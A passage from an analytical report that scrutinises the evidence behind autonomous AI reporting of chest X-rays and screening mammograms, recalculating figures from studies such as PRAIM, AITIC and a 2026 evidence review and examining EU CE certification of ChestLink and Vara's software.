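The GP study had a weaker reference standard. Only one radiologist reviewed each cleared exam, and the same radiologist reviewed 84% of them. The study audited only cleared exams, so the reviewers presumably knew, as in Oulu, that the software had called every one normal. For the same reason, the results can't show how many of the other exams were abnormal or what the software's sensitivity was. All five authors worked for Behold.ai or had a financial stake in it.

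Red dot issued its reports automatically, but as part of the audit a radiologist checked each cleared exam, on average three hours and 50 minutes after the hospital had submitted it. Smith and colleagues present this check as an important way to catch the software's mistakes, so the study is a better test of fast software followed by a radiologist's check than of software working alone.

### The evidence review of January 2026

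*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* combines 11 studies and concludes that AI is ready to sort chest X-rays autonomously. It reports that AI cleared an average of 42.3% of exams, but that figure is based on several mistakes. For example, it treats the percentage of normal exams cleared in the Danish study as a percentage of all exams.

| | Cleared share in the review | Cleared share from the study's own counts |
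|---|---|---|
| East Kent (qXR) | 39.3% | 26.7% |
| Dutch hospitals (Lunit) | 53.0% | 18.8% at the strict threshold |
| Danish hospitals (ChestLink) | 28.0% | 8.5% |
| India | 99.8% | None given |

The East Kent figure is the share of exams that were normal, whether or not the software cleared them. The Dutch figure is wrong in the same way as the Danish one. The review also gives a sensitivity of 92% for the Dutch study, which is the share of normal exams the software cleared at the other threshold. It lists 18 missed abnormal exams, although the software missed 60 at one threshold and 311 at the other.

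The Indian figure of 99.8% is the precision reported in *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian, Jaikumar and colleagues, 2025). Precision is the percentage of exams flagged as abnormal that really were abnormal, so it doesn't measure how many exams the software cleared.

The review's other numbers for this study appear to follow from the same mistake. If the software had cleared 99.8% of the 1,012,851 exams, it would have cleared 1,010,825. At the paper's negative predictive value of 99.9%, 1,011 of those would be misses, which is the number in the review. At 99.8% precision, 2,022 of the remaining 2,026 exams would be correctly flagged, which also matches. Together, the misses and the correctly flagged exams make 3,033 abnormal exams. Dividing 2,022 by 3,033 gives the review's sensitivity of 66.7%, while the Indian researchers reported 99.6%.

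Their own overall sensitivity of 99.6% is also hard to trust, because it is higher than the result for any age group, the best of which was 98.3%. A table of post-deployment results lists a sensitivity of 100.35% for tuberculosis, which is impossible. In any case, radiologists reviewed the software's output and accepted or rejected each finding.

The review reports 42.3% as a weighted average, but it equals the unweighted average of the 12 datasets in its table, so a study of 810 X-rays counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of exams would have given 77%, but three studies supplied 98% of the exams, and neither average would help a hospital predict its own workload.

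After the corrections, and without the Indian study, the systems cleared between 8.5% and about 30% of X-rays among hospital patients, and between 43% and 72% in screening. The screening results include 54.8% from a Moscow study that has the same first author as the review. The review treats that figure as the expected benchmark. The average of 42.3% falls between the two ranges, so it doesn't represent either group.

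The pooled specificity is 94.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, so the software might clear anything from about half of normal exams to nearly all of them. The pooled sensitivity of 97.8% includes the erroneous Dutch and Indian figures, which makes it less reliable than its apparent precision suggests. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold chosen in each study, so the average does not describe chest X-ray software in general.

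The review rates the certainty of its evidence as low. It judges five of the 11 studies to be at high risk of bias and counts only two as prospective. These ratings give little support to its conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical practice. The results from the five NHS sites are a better guide for a British hospital. They suggest that AI could report about a fifth of the hospital's chest X-rays without a human read, with roughly one known significant miss for every 400 of them.

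## What studies of mammography found

Breast screening is easier to study than chest X-rays because researchers are looking for one disease, and a biopsy can confirm it. But in all the main mammography studies, as in the chest X-ray studies, radiologists also read the exams that the software would have cleared.

### Early simulations

In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), Alejandro Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated clearing with an early version of Transpara. They took about 2,650 mammograms that 101 radiologists had already read for nine other studies, and changed the radiologists' verdict to normal wherever the software's score was low. Clearing exams that scored 5 or less removed 47% of all exams and 7% of those with cancer. Clearing only those that scored 1 or 2 removed 17% and 1%, respectively.

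These percentages don't transfer well to a screening programme. A quarter of the exams had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in screening, and about half came from ordinary clinical practice. Doctors had found some of the cancers by touch or ultrasound, so the mammograms may have shown very little. The paper shows a mammogram of one cancer that scored 1 or 2 and that none of six radiologists had recalled. The 7% may therefore overstate the share of cancers that clearing exams this way would miss in screening.

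A more realistic test used exams from BreastScreen Norway, which invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) ran a later version of Transpara on 99,489 past exams from Stavanger and Bergen. Clearing exams with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed 70.8% of exams from human reading and missed 21 of the 688 cancers that screening had found (3.1%). Clearing only those with scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 55.4% and missed 15 of the cancers.

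A score of 7 looks like a sensible cutoff. Also clearing exams that scored 8 would have removed another 8,510 exams from human reading, but these contained 21 cancers, as many as all exams scoring 1 to 7 combined.

Seven of the 21 cancers with scores of 1 to 7 were in women with the fattiest breasts, who had only 81 of the 688 cancers. This is surprising, because fatty breasts are the easiest for radiologists to read. The software gave low scores to 79% of these women's exams and 69% of other women's exams, so it may give low scores more readily when breasts are fatty. None of the 38 cancers in extremely dense breasts scored below 9.

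The 3.1% leaves out interval cancers. Of the 195 women who developed one, 64 had an earlier exam that scored 1 to 7. With both kinds of cancer included, the software would have cleared 85 of 883, or 9.6%. Two radiologists had already passed 64 of those 85, so only the other 21 would have been additional misses.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a newer Norwegian simulation that covered 30,724 *tomosynthesis* exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices. The software would have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. Giving it each woman's earlier images did not make it noticeably more accurate.

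### What PRAIM found

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as the first Norwegian one and used live exams. Twelve sites screened 463,094 women between July 2021 and February 2023. The researchers analysed 461,818 of them, excluding those with cancelled exams or missing outcomes.

For each exam, each radiologist chose whether to submit the report in Vara's viewer, which showed the software's "normal" tags and its alerts, or in their usual viewer. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers chose Vara's viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

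Because radiologists could choose their viewer, the control group ended up with more than its share of suspicious exams. Radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklists beforehand, and some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual one for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, which helps when reading a suspicious exam, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus conference.

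Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% more (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that chance could easily explain.

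The weighting correction goes in the right direction, because the radiologists' habits had moved cancers into the control group, but it accounts for more than half of the corrected gap in detection rates. Without it, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

Ductal carcinoma in situ made up about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. These are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. The increase in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group also found fewer high-grade invasive cancers, which tend to grow fastest and are the most important to catch early. They found 0.6 per 1,000, compared with 0.8 in the other group. This difference may be a chance result among many comparisons, and more of the AI group's cancers had no recorded grade.

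The software tagged 262,055 exams (56.7%) as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them. That is one cancer in about 5,800 tagged exams, and 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study.

The radiologists also recalled 3,022 women with tagged exams who turned out not to have cancer. Clearing the tagged exams would therefore have spared 67 women a false alarm for each cancer missed. It would also have saved about 126 hours of reading per missed cancer, if both radiologists took the AI group's mean of 39 seconds for each tagged exam.

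### The scenario with no human read

The Next Web points out that PRAIM did not test the autonomous mode that Vara later had certified. After the main analysis, however, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. They treated every tagged exam in the AI group as normal, removed the recalls radiologists had made and the cancers they had found from those exams, and compared the result with the control group.

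| Per 1,000 women, after correction | Control group | AI group as it happened | AI group with tagged exams unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Exams sent to consensus | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Women recalled | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Women who had a biopsy | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

With the tagged exams unread, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall was 15.0% lower. Vara's *PRAIM*, a company article about the study, emphasises that detection improved even without a radiologist reading these exams, and calls this "a practical path forward".

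The figures are right, but the gain in detection came from the exams that radiologists still read, not from leaving exams unread. The software's alerts on those exams led to 204 diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. In the scenario, leaving exams unread removed 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers (1.2%) from the count, too few to change the rounded rate in the table.

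A programme could therefore switch on the alerts, keep reading every exam, and find slightly more cancers than in the scenario. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of clearing alone. Clearing misses a few cancers, but it reduces recalls by about five per 1,000 women and cuts the number of exams to read by more than half. That may well be a good trade, but it is not evidence that clearing exams improves detection.

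The scenario also counts only cancers that radiologists found. Eisemann and colleagues followed each woman for at least 200 days, enough to complete the records of cancers found by screening but far too little to collect interval cancers.

### Cancers found with and without the tag

Vara's viewer labelled the tagged exams as normal and offered a separate list for reading them quickly one after another. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds on exams with no label. People tend to defer to a computer's judgement (*automation bias*), so the label may have led some radiologists to miss cancers they would otherwise have seen. In that case, the scenario would make clearing look safer than it is, because it compares the software with readers who were already relying on it.

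The study's counts of what radiologists found in tagged exams with and without Vara's viewer allow a rough check. The rates in this table are calculated from those counts, not taken from the paper, and are not corrected for differences between the groups.

| | With Vara's viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exams tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found in them | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 tagged exams | 0.13 | 0.23 |
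| Recalls per 1,000 tagged exams | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 tagged exams | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| All other exams | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Cancers found in them | 1,659 | 1,177 |
| Cancers per 1,000 other exams | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Radiologists found 45% fewer cancers per tagged exam with Vara's viewer than without it. They found 20 cancers in the AI group's tagged exams, and would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The numbers are small, though, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15.

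The recall figures don't fit automation bias well, though it is an obvious explanation. If radiologists had deferred to the tag, they should have recalled fewer women with tagged exams. They recalled slightly more, and they sent about 5% of tagged exams to consensus in both groups. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these raw counts show no sign of that. Differences between screening sites could be hiding an effect, since some radiologists hardly ever used Vara's viewer and may also have had different recall habits.

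Selection could also explain the gap. Comparing only exams with the same tag removes the bias from radiologists switching viewers because of the tag, but they may also have switched because of something they saw. Suppose a radiologist opened a tagged exam in Vara's viewer, noticed a suspicious spot and moved to the usual viewer to enlarge it. If the second reader didn't use Vara's viewer either, the exam and its likely cancer would count in the control group. The higher biopsy rate in the control group is consistent with this.

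The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If selection is responsible, the best estimate comes from both groups combined, at one cancer in about 5,800 cleared exams. If automation bias is responsible, the control group gives the better estimate, one in about 4,300.

A prudent plan would assume the higher rate. A programme that screened 100,000 women and cleared 56.7% of their exams would miss about 13 cancers that radiologists would have found. At the control group's detection rate, the programme would normally find about 570 cancers, so the loss would be 2.3%. This is close to the Norwegian result, in which clearing exams with scores of 1 to 5 would have covered a similar share of exams and missed 2.2% of the cancers.

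### The Córdoba trial

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, avoided the problem of self-selection by applying two reading strategies to every exam. Their trial, AITIC, covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and January 2024. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, which reproduces the trial's registration, describes both strategies. In the standard one, two radiologists read each exam independently without AI. In the other, Transpara scored each exam first. Exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human read, and two radiologists read the higher-scoring exams with Transpara's help.

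The researchers had expected to cut reading by more than half, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*. The software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports an actual reduction of 63.6% in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026). The results by image type also come from Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

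| | All exams | Ordinary mammograms | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31,301 | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Reduction in reading | 63.6% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | From 6.3 to 7.3 | Up by 1.6 | No significant change |
| Recall rate | From 4.8% to 5.5% | Up by 1.3 points | No significant change |

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes the results as consistent across ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis. The workload results were consistent, but almost all of the increase in detection and recall came from ordinary mammograms. The software may have added less with tomosynthesis because thin slices already make it easier for radiologists to see a tumour behind other tissue.

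As in PRAIM, all the gain in detection must have come from exams that radiologists read in both strategies. But the recall rate rose in Córdoba, while it fell in PRAIM's unread scenario. Clearing exams removes some recalls in any programme, so the AI support in Córdoba must have added more recalls than clearing removed.

The difference may come from how the two programmes decide whom to recall. In Córdoba, either radiologist can recall a woman, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*. In Germany, a consensus conference discusses the exam first and can dismiss a false alarm from the software.

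The AI strategy recalled about seven more women for each additional cancer it found, similar to the seven to eight women recalled per cancer under standard reading. But the gain might be partly an artefact of the comparison. The programme's radiologists had used AI support since March 2021, so the standard readings may have come from radiologists who were used to that support and were now working without it.

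### What reading every exam both ways can show

The paired design compares the two strategies in the same women, so differences in age or risk can't explain the results. It also reveals some of the software's misses directly, because two radiologists read the cleared exams without AI and could recall any woman whose exam looked suspicious. Unlike many of PRAIM's readers, they saw no normal tag that could influence them.

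ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. In 10 of the 11 cases the AI strategy missed, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, which suggests that most of the 11 were hard to see. A programme with a single reader would have missed some of these 10 anyway.

The counts of missed cancers, 11 for the AI strategy and 54 for standard reading, do not quite fit the published detection rates. If both counts were complete, the AI strategy would have found 43 more cancers than standard reading, but rates of 7.3 and 6.3 per 1,000 imply only about 31 more. Perhaps the 11 are just the cancers in cleared exams, and the AI strategy missed about a dozen more in exams that radiologists read. Either way, the cleared exams would contain no more than 11 of the roughly 197 cancers found by standard reading, or 5.6%. Eleven cancers in about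 19,900 cleared exams is one in 1,800, a considerably higher rate than in PRAIM.

The trial cannot show how many cancers both strategies missed in the cleared exams. It also cannot show what happens to a woman whose cancer the software clears, because in Córdoba the standard readers were there to catch it. Some of the 11 cancers might have grown into a lump within months and others might have stayed small until the next screen two years later, and a programme that left the exams unread would have to find out how often each happens.

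For tomosynthesis, clearing about two-thirds of the exams made no significant difference to detection. At the overall rate of 6.3 per 1,000, standard reading would have found about 88 cancers among the 13,968 women. If clearing had lost 5% of them, the trial could not have distinguished the difference of four or five cancers from chance. Extra cancers found elsewhere with AI support could also have offset such a loss.

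### A US study with a year of follow-up

Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested Transpara against a stronger reference standard than the cancers found by screening. They ran the software on exams from 2010 to 2019 and checked a state cancer registry for any breast cancer diagnosed within a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025), so cancers the radiologist had missed could also count against the software.

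The study covered 26,693 ordinary mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis exams. Transpara rated 58.2% of the ordinary mammograms and 68.1% of the tomosynthesis exams as low-risk, according to AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging*. If a programme had reported these low-risk exams as normal with no human read, the software's sensitivity would have been 94.0% for ordinary mammograms and 89.2% for tomosynthesis.

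The negative predictive value was at least 99.8% for both, but the sensitivity is more informative. For tomosynthesis, the published percentages imply only 37 cancers, so a sensitivity of 89.2% means four of them were in the low-risk category. With so few cancers, the true sensitivity could be much higher or lower.

AuntMinnie's report focuses on the software's false-alarm rate. If every woman whose ordinary mammogram fell outside the low-risk category had been recalled for tests, the recall rate would have been 41.8%, compared with the radiologists' 7.2%. This difference matters little when the software is used to clear normal exams, because a radiologist would read the others before any recall. The software's sensitivity was higher than the radiologists' (94.0% versus 88.6%), but as with ChestLink, that does not mean it was better at finding disease.

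The cancers in the low-risk category tended to be small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists can probably trust low-risk results without harming patients "in the context of an annual screening program" (quoted in Hall, 2025, *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*). The annual interval matters because a missed cancer has twice as long to grow in Norway or Córdoba, where women are screened every two years. A year of follow-up would also leave out many of the cancers that European programmes would count as interval cancers.

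The next table compares the cancers in cleared exams across the studies. Several entries are calculated from published figures, and those for Córdoba and UCLA are approximate.

| | Norway, scores 1 to 7 | PRAIM | Córdoba | UCLA, ordinary mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared share | 70.8% | 56.7% | 64% | 58.2% |
| Cancers in cleared exams | 21 | 45 | At most 11 | 9 |
| As a share of the cancers counted | 3.1% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
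| Cleared exams per cancer | 3,400 | 5,800 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Readers saw the software's result | No | Often | No | No |
| Cancers missed by radiologists count | No | No | No | Yes, for one year |

PRAIM has the lowest miss rate, but its readers often saw the tag, and it counted only cancers they found. The UCLA study has the highest, partly because it also counted cancers that radiologists had missed. Adding interval cancers to the Norwegian figures raises the share of cancers cleared from 3.1% to 9.6%. This table therefore doesn't show that Vara is better than Transpara.

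### Interval cancers as a measure of misses

Interval cancers include some that radiologists overlooked, and they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found by screening. In Norway, the invasive interval cancers with Transpara scores below 10 had a median diameter of 24 mm, compared with 13 mm for the screen-detected cancers with such scores.

Many interval cancers may have followed PRAIM's tagged exams. In the Norwegian data, doctors diagnosed 44 interval cancers after 55,150 exams with scores of 1 to 5. At the same rate, there would be about 210 interval cancers after PRAIM's 262,055 tagged exams, in addition to the 45 cancers that radiologists found. This estimate is rough because the software and the women were different.

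An interval cancer can follow a cleared exam even when the software made no mistake, because some of these cancers grow between screens and others are present but don't show on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancer. They saw signs of cancer in the mammograms of 37 women and none in those of the other 82.

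A similar review of tomosynthesis exams, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, sorted 46 interval cancers more finely. Radiologists judged that eight had been missed outright, 10 had faint but significant signs, nine had only vague signs, and 19 had none. The reviewers knew that cancer had followed, which makes faint signs easier to recognise, so a careful reader at the time may have caught fewer than the 18 cancers in the first two groups.

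The software and radiologists also miss some of the same cancers. *External validation of a commercial artificial intelligence algorithm on a diverse population* (2025), another UCLA study, applied AI to exams that radiologists had called normal but that were followed by a cancer within a year. The AI detected 7 of 13 cancers on ordinary mammograms and 4 of 10 on tomosynthesis. The other 12 would have been missed with or without a human read. Alerts for cancers like the 11 it detected could make up for some of those missed when AI clears exams that no human reads.

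To measure how clearing affects interval cancers, a trial would have to randomly assign women to have their low-risk exams read or left unread. The nearest equivalent is MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,915 women in which one reader still read the low-risk exams. It found that AI-supported screening was no worse than double reading on interval cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

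Even a very large trial might miss a small increase in interval cancers. Suppose two women in 1,000 normally develop an interval cancer and clearing adds 0.2 per 1,000, which is roughly what the Norwegian figures imply if every cancer in a cleared exam later turns up as an interval cancer. A trial would need more than 800,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having radiologists read the cleared exams, as in Córdoba, is a far more efficient way to find the additional cancers that clearing would miss. The interval-cancer rate is better for ruling out a large increase.

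Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women in PRAIM for two to three years. PRAIM's last mammogram was in February 2023, but no interval-cancer results seem to have appeared for PRAIM or AITIC by early December 2026. PRAIM's interval-cancer results could help explain why radiologists using Vara's viewer found fewer cancers in tagged exams. If automation bias was the cause, about 16 missed cancers should eventually turn up among the AI group's tagged exams, either as interval cancers or at the next screen. They may be hard to pick out, because at the Norwegian rate that group would have had about 120 interval cancers anyway.

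## What European certification examined

In the studies of ChestLink and Vara's software, radiologists also read the exams that the software would have cleared. Both products nevertheless hold European certificates for reporting exams with no human read. Each certificate is based on evidence that the company compiled and a private organisation checked. Most of that evidence is unpublished.

### How a product gets a CE mark

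The CE mark on a medical device is the maker's declaration that the device meets European law. The EU has no agency that approves devices itself, as the FDA does in the US. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker first needs a certificate from a *notified body*, a private organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body.

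Certification starts with the *intended purpose*, the maker's statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who will use it. Two products can contain the same neural network but have different intended purposes, such as suggesting a normal report and issuing one. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective for its intended purpose.

The maker puts its evidence in a technical file, which describes the design, lists the ways the device could harm someone and what the maker has done about each, and includes an evaluation of the clinical data. European law generally requires a new clinical study only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so a maker of X-ray software can rely largely on past images.

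The notified body then inspects the company's quality management (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) and assesses the technical documentation. An official notice of one Swedish body's powers, published by TÜV NORD (2025), lists these as separate procedures. The notified body might not study every product's file, because notified bodies also work by sampling (Kiwa, *Frequently Asked Questions about Medical Devices*). For Class IIb, European law requires them to assess at least one representative device from each group of similar devices. A certificate lasts up to five years.

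Outsiders see very little of the evidence that notified bodies review. Makers of implants and Class III devices have to publish a summary of each device's safety and clinical performance, but makers of Class IIb software do not. A hospital can ask the company for its evidence before buying, but a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared has no comparable way to find out what the notified body saw.

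### What Class IIb means

MedTech Dive describes Class IIb as medium to high risk. The class depends on how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone, not on how often the software is wrong. Diagnostic software is Class IIa by default, Class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously damage a person's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

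The law sets no minimum sensitivity for any of these classes. Software that wrongly clears 1% of abnormal exams and software that wrongly clears 10% could both be in Class IIb if the notified body accepts the maker's case that the benefits outweigh the risks. Class IIb also does not indicate whether a radiologist reads the exams. Vara's earlier certifications were also Class IIb, according to The Next Web, although a radiologist still read every exam.

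Software that clears mammograms arguably belongs in Class III, because a missed cancer can be fatal. A maker might reply that a miss only delays the diagnosis, since the woman can still see a doctor about a lump or come back for her next screen. That reply is weaker for a fast-growing cancer. Class III would require the notified body to assess the product's own file and the maker to publish a summary.

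### The wording of ChestLink's certificate

According to Oxipit, ChestLink's certificate is for a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting". The wording does not mention autonomy, normal exams or the absence of a radiologist. It could equally describe a product that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct.

ChestLink's intended purpose permits it to skip the human read. According to its entry in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices (available through the website beudamed), the software evaluates X-rays without a radiologist's involvement. If it confidently rules out "actionable radiological findings", it generates the report in place of a radiologist. The entry lists ChestLink as on the market in 32 countries, including the UK and Turkey.

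The word "actionable" makes this purpose looser than Oxipit's publicity, which describes X-rays "featuring no abnormalities". Under the registered purpose, a cleared exam can contain findings as long as none of them calls for action, so clearing an exam with a healed rib fracture is not an error. Most of the findings that reviewers dismissed in Oulu would presumably not count as errors either. A hospital that reads only the publicity might expect every cleared exam to be free of findings.

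The certificate falls under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the stricter law that replaced Europe's older device directive on 26 May 2021. Another EUDAMED record on beudamed lists the current certificate under the MDR and gives 23 February 2022 as the issue date of the first certificate, which has the same number. Notified bodies could no longer issue new certificates under the old directive by then, so the first certificate must have been under the MDR too. Oxipit announced the first certificate about five weeks after its issue date.

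The certificate covers Oxipit's quality management for a group of Class IIb software, not one named product. The notified body probably assessed ChestLink itself, since Oxipit presented the certificate as ChestLink's. But the certificate alone does not prove this, because notified bodies are allowed to assess just a sample of the products in a group.

### The evidence ChestLink had in 2022

The main evidence Oxipit made public was a pilot in which people checked ChestLink's reports. The pilot ran at several hospitals and clinics for more than a year, and ChestLink processed over 500,000 X-rays. Gediminas Peksys, then Oxipit's chief executive, said that a sensitivity of 99% had "translated to zero clinically relevant errors" at the pilot sites.

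Both halves of that claim can be true only if every miss was trivial. At 99% sensitivity, ChestLink reports one abnormal exam in 100 as normal. If 20% of the 500,000 exams were abnormal, the lowest share Oxipit gives for primary care, ChestLink would have missed about 1,000 of them. If half were abnormal, it would have missed about 2,500.

At the rate of significant misses later found in Birmingham, a pilot of this size would have produced about 90, and at Oulu's rate about 470. It is therefore hard to believe that the software's accuracy alone explains why Oxipit reported no clinically relevant errors. Patients at the pilot sites may have been healthier, Oxipit may have defined a clinically relevant error more narrowly, or staff may have overlooked some misses. Radiologists may also have corrected misses before they affected anyone, with Oxipit counting only errors that reached patients.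 In that case, the absence of errors would be partly due to the radiologists and would not show what happens without them.

Later evidence supports the figure of 99% better. Plesner and colleagues measured 99.1% in Danish hospitals, using a stricter definition of normal than the one in ChestLink's registered purpose, but they published in 2023, a year after the certificate. The Oulu study, co-written by an Oxipit employee, also appeared after certification, and the Birmingham results came later still. The notified body may have seen unpublished tests on other sets of X-rays, but in early 2022 a hospital had little evidence beyond Oxipit's own claims.

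Oxipit's current certificate is a revision from February 2024, so the notified body could have considered the Danish study. There is no public record of whether it did. The certificate expires on 22 February 2027, and renewal would be a natural time to ask for results from hospitals that have used ChestLink without supervision.

### What Vara's two certificates allow

Vara reached autonomous reporting in two steps. The first was a certificate, received on 15 October 2025, for its software to act as an independent second reader in both screening and diagnostic use, according to Vara (2025). One radiologist still reads every exam in this arrangement.

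The certificate that Vara announced on 2 September 2026 allows the software to report exams on its own if it classifies them as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate applies only to organised screening, so it excludes the women with symptoms whom the second-reader certificate covers. That restriction is sensible because cancer is far more common among women with a lump, and the same software would therefore miss more cancers per exam it cleared. Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for this certificate.

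The Next Web notes that Vara has not named the notified body. If Vara named it, screening programmes would know whom to ask about the assessment and whether that organisation had assessed similar software before, though they still would not see the evidence.

The CE mark allows Vara to sell the software for this use, but national guidelines determine whether a screening programme may adopt it. The imaging company RT Medical points out that the mark does not settle who is responsible if a woman develops cancer after software alone has reported her mammogram as normal. The company says that in most countries, radiology reporting is a medical act that only a licensed doctor can perform.

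### Monitoring as part of the application

Vara largely credits its monitoring system, ATMON, for the 2026 certificate. ATMON checks for signs that the software's performance has changed at a site and can return the site to full radiologist reading. Vara argues that algorithm performance was no longer the main obstacle to autonomous reading. It was more concerned that even good software can perform worse with new X-ray machines, at new clinics or in a different age group.

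This emphasis differs from the year before, when Vara (2025) wrote of its second-reader certificate that PRAIM had made the approval possible and that regulators had also recognised the company's monitoring. Both accounts come from the company, and the notified body has published nothing showing how much weight it gave to PRAIM or to the monitoring.

Monitoring is a legitimate part of an application, since European law requires makers to control risks and monitor a device after sale. But it cannot replace evidence that the software was good enough to begin with, because a system that detects changes from a site's normal performance would not detect a miss rate that was steady but too high.

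The monitoring data might nevertheless be the best evidence in the file. Vara says it has tracked every case since its first German ones in 2019. In 2025 its platform handled more than 1.5 million mammograms a year. At PRAIM's rates, the software would tag about 850,000 of these as normal each year, and radiologists would find about 150 cancers among them. PRAIM had only 45 such cancers. A few years of these data could show whether the software misses more cancers at particular clinics or with particular machines. Vara has not published the data, so screening programmes cannot tell whether the notified body saw such an analysis.

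### Whether PRAIM tested the right thing

PRAIM did not test the autonomous mode, as The Next Web and RT Medical both point out, but Eisemann and colleagues did calculate what the results would have been if the tagged exams had gone unread. RT Medical adds that Vara funded the study.

Someone has to look at a cleared exam, or follow the woman for years, to find out whether the software missed a cancer, so having radiologists read the tagged exams is not in itself a flaw. Experts also graded the retinas of patients in the trial that led to the approval of IDx-DR. If no one had read PRAIM's tagged exams, researchers could not have counted the 45 cancers among them at the time.

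The calculation gives a good estimate of what radiologists found in tagged exams, but not of how much cancer was present, because the radiologists could see the tags and PRAIM has not reported interval cancers.

The calculation also assumed that two radiologists would read every exam the software did not clear, but the 2026 certificate requires only one. The table shows who reads which exams in each arrangement.

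| | Exams the software calls normal | All other exams |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM as it happened | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| PRAIM's calculation | No one | Two radiologists |
| Second-reader certificate (2025) | One radiologist and the software | One radiologist and the software |
| Autonomous certificate (2026) | No one | At least one radiologist |

Dropping the second radiologist could lead to more missed cancers than leaving cleared exams unread. At the cautious rate from PRAIM, clearing exams would miss about 13 cancers per 100,000 women that radiologists would have found. The European Commission estimates that a second reader finds about 100 more cancers per 100,000 women, and most of these would probably be in exams that the software does not clear. That estimate comes from film mammograms read without AI, and Vara's alerts might make up for much of the loss. But PRAIM did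 not test a single radiologist working with alerts, so a cautious programme would start by keeping both readers for exams that the software does not clear.

The certified product also differs from the one in PRAIM. Vara described the software it had certified in October 2025 as new, while PRAIM's last mammogram was in February 2023. In PRAIM the developers fixed the thresholds in advance, whereas ATMON now sets them for each site. According to RT Medical, the certificate covers tomosynthesis as well as ordinary mammograms, but the women in PRAIM had ordinary mammograms. PRAIM's figures therefore describe an older version and don't directly measure performance on tomosynthesis. The newer version may well be better, and Vara presumably gave the notified body separate test results for it.

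PRAIM supports the 2026 certificate well on one question: how many cancers radiologists would have found in the exams that the software labels normal. No published study, including PRAIM, has tested Vara's autonomous mode in live use. A programme could therefore reasonably begin with a period in which radiologists read the exams labelled normal without seeing the software's result, as they did in Córdoba.

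### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Vara presents ATMON as a way to meet the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which explains official guidance on the Act, says that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but that this does not change their class under device law. Both ChestLink and Vara's software need a notified body, so the duties should in time apply to them.

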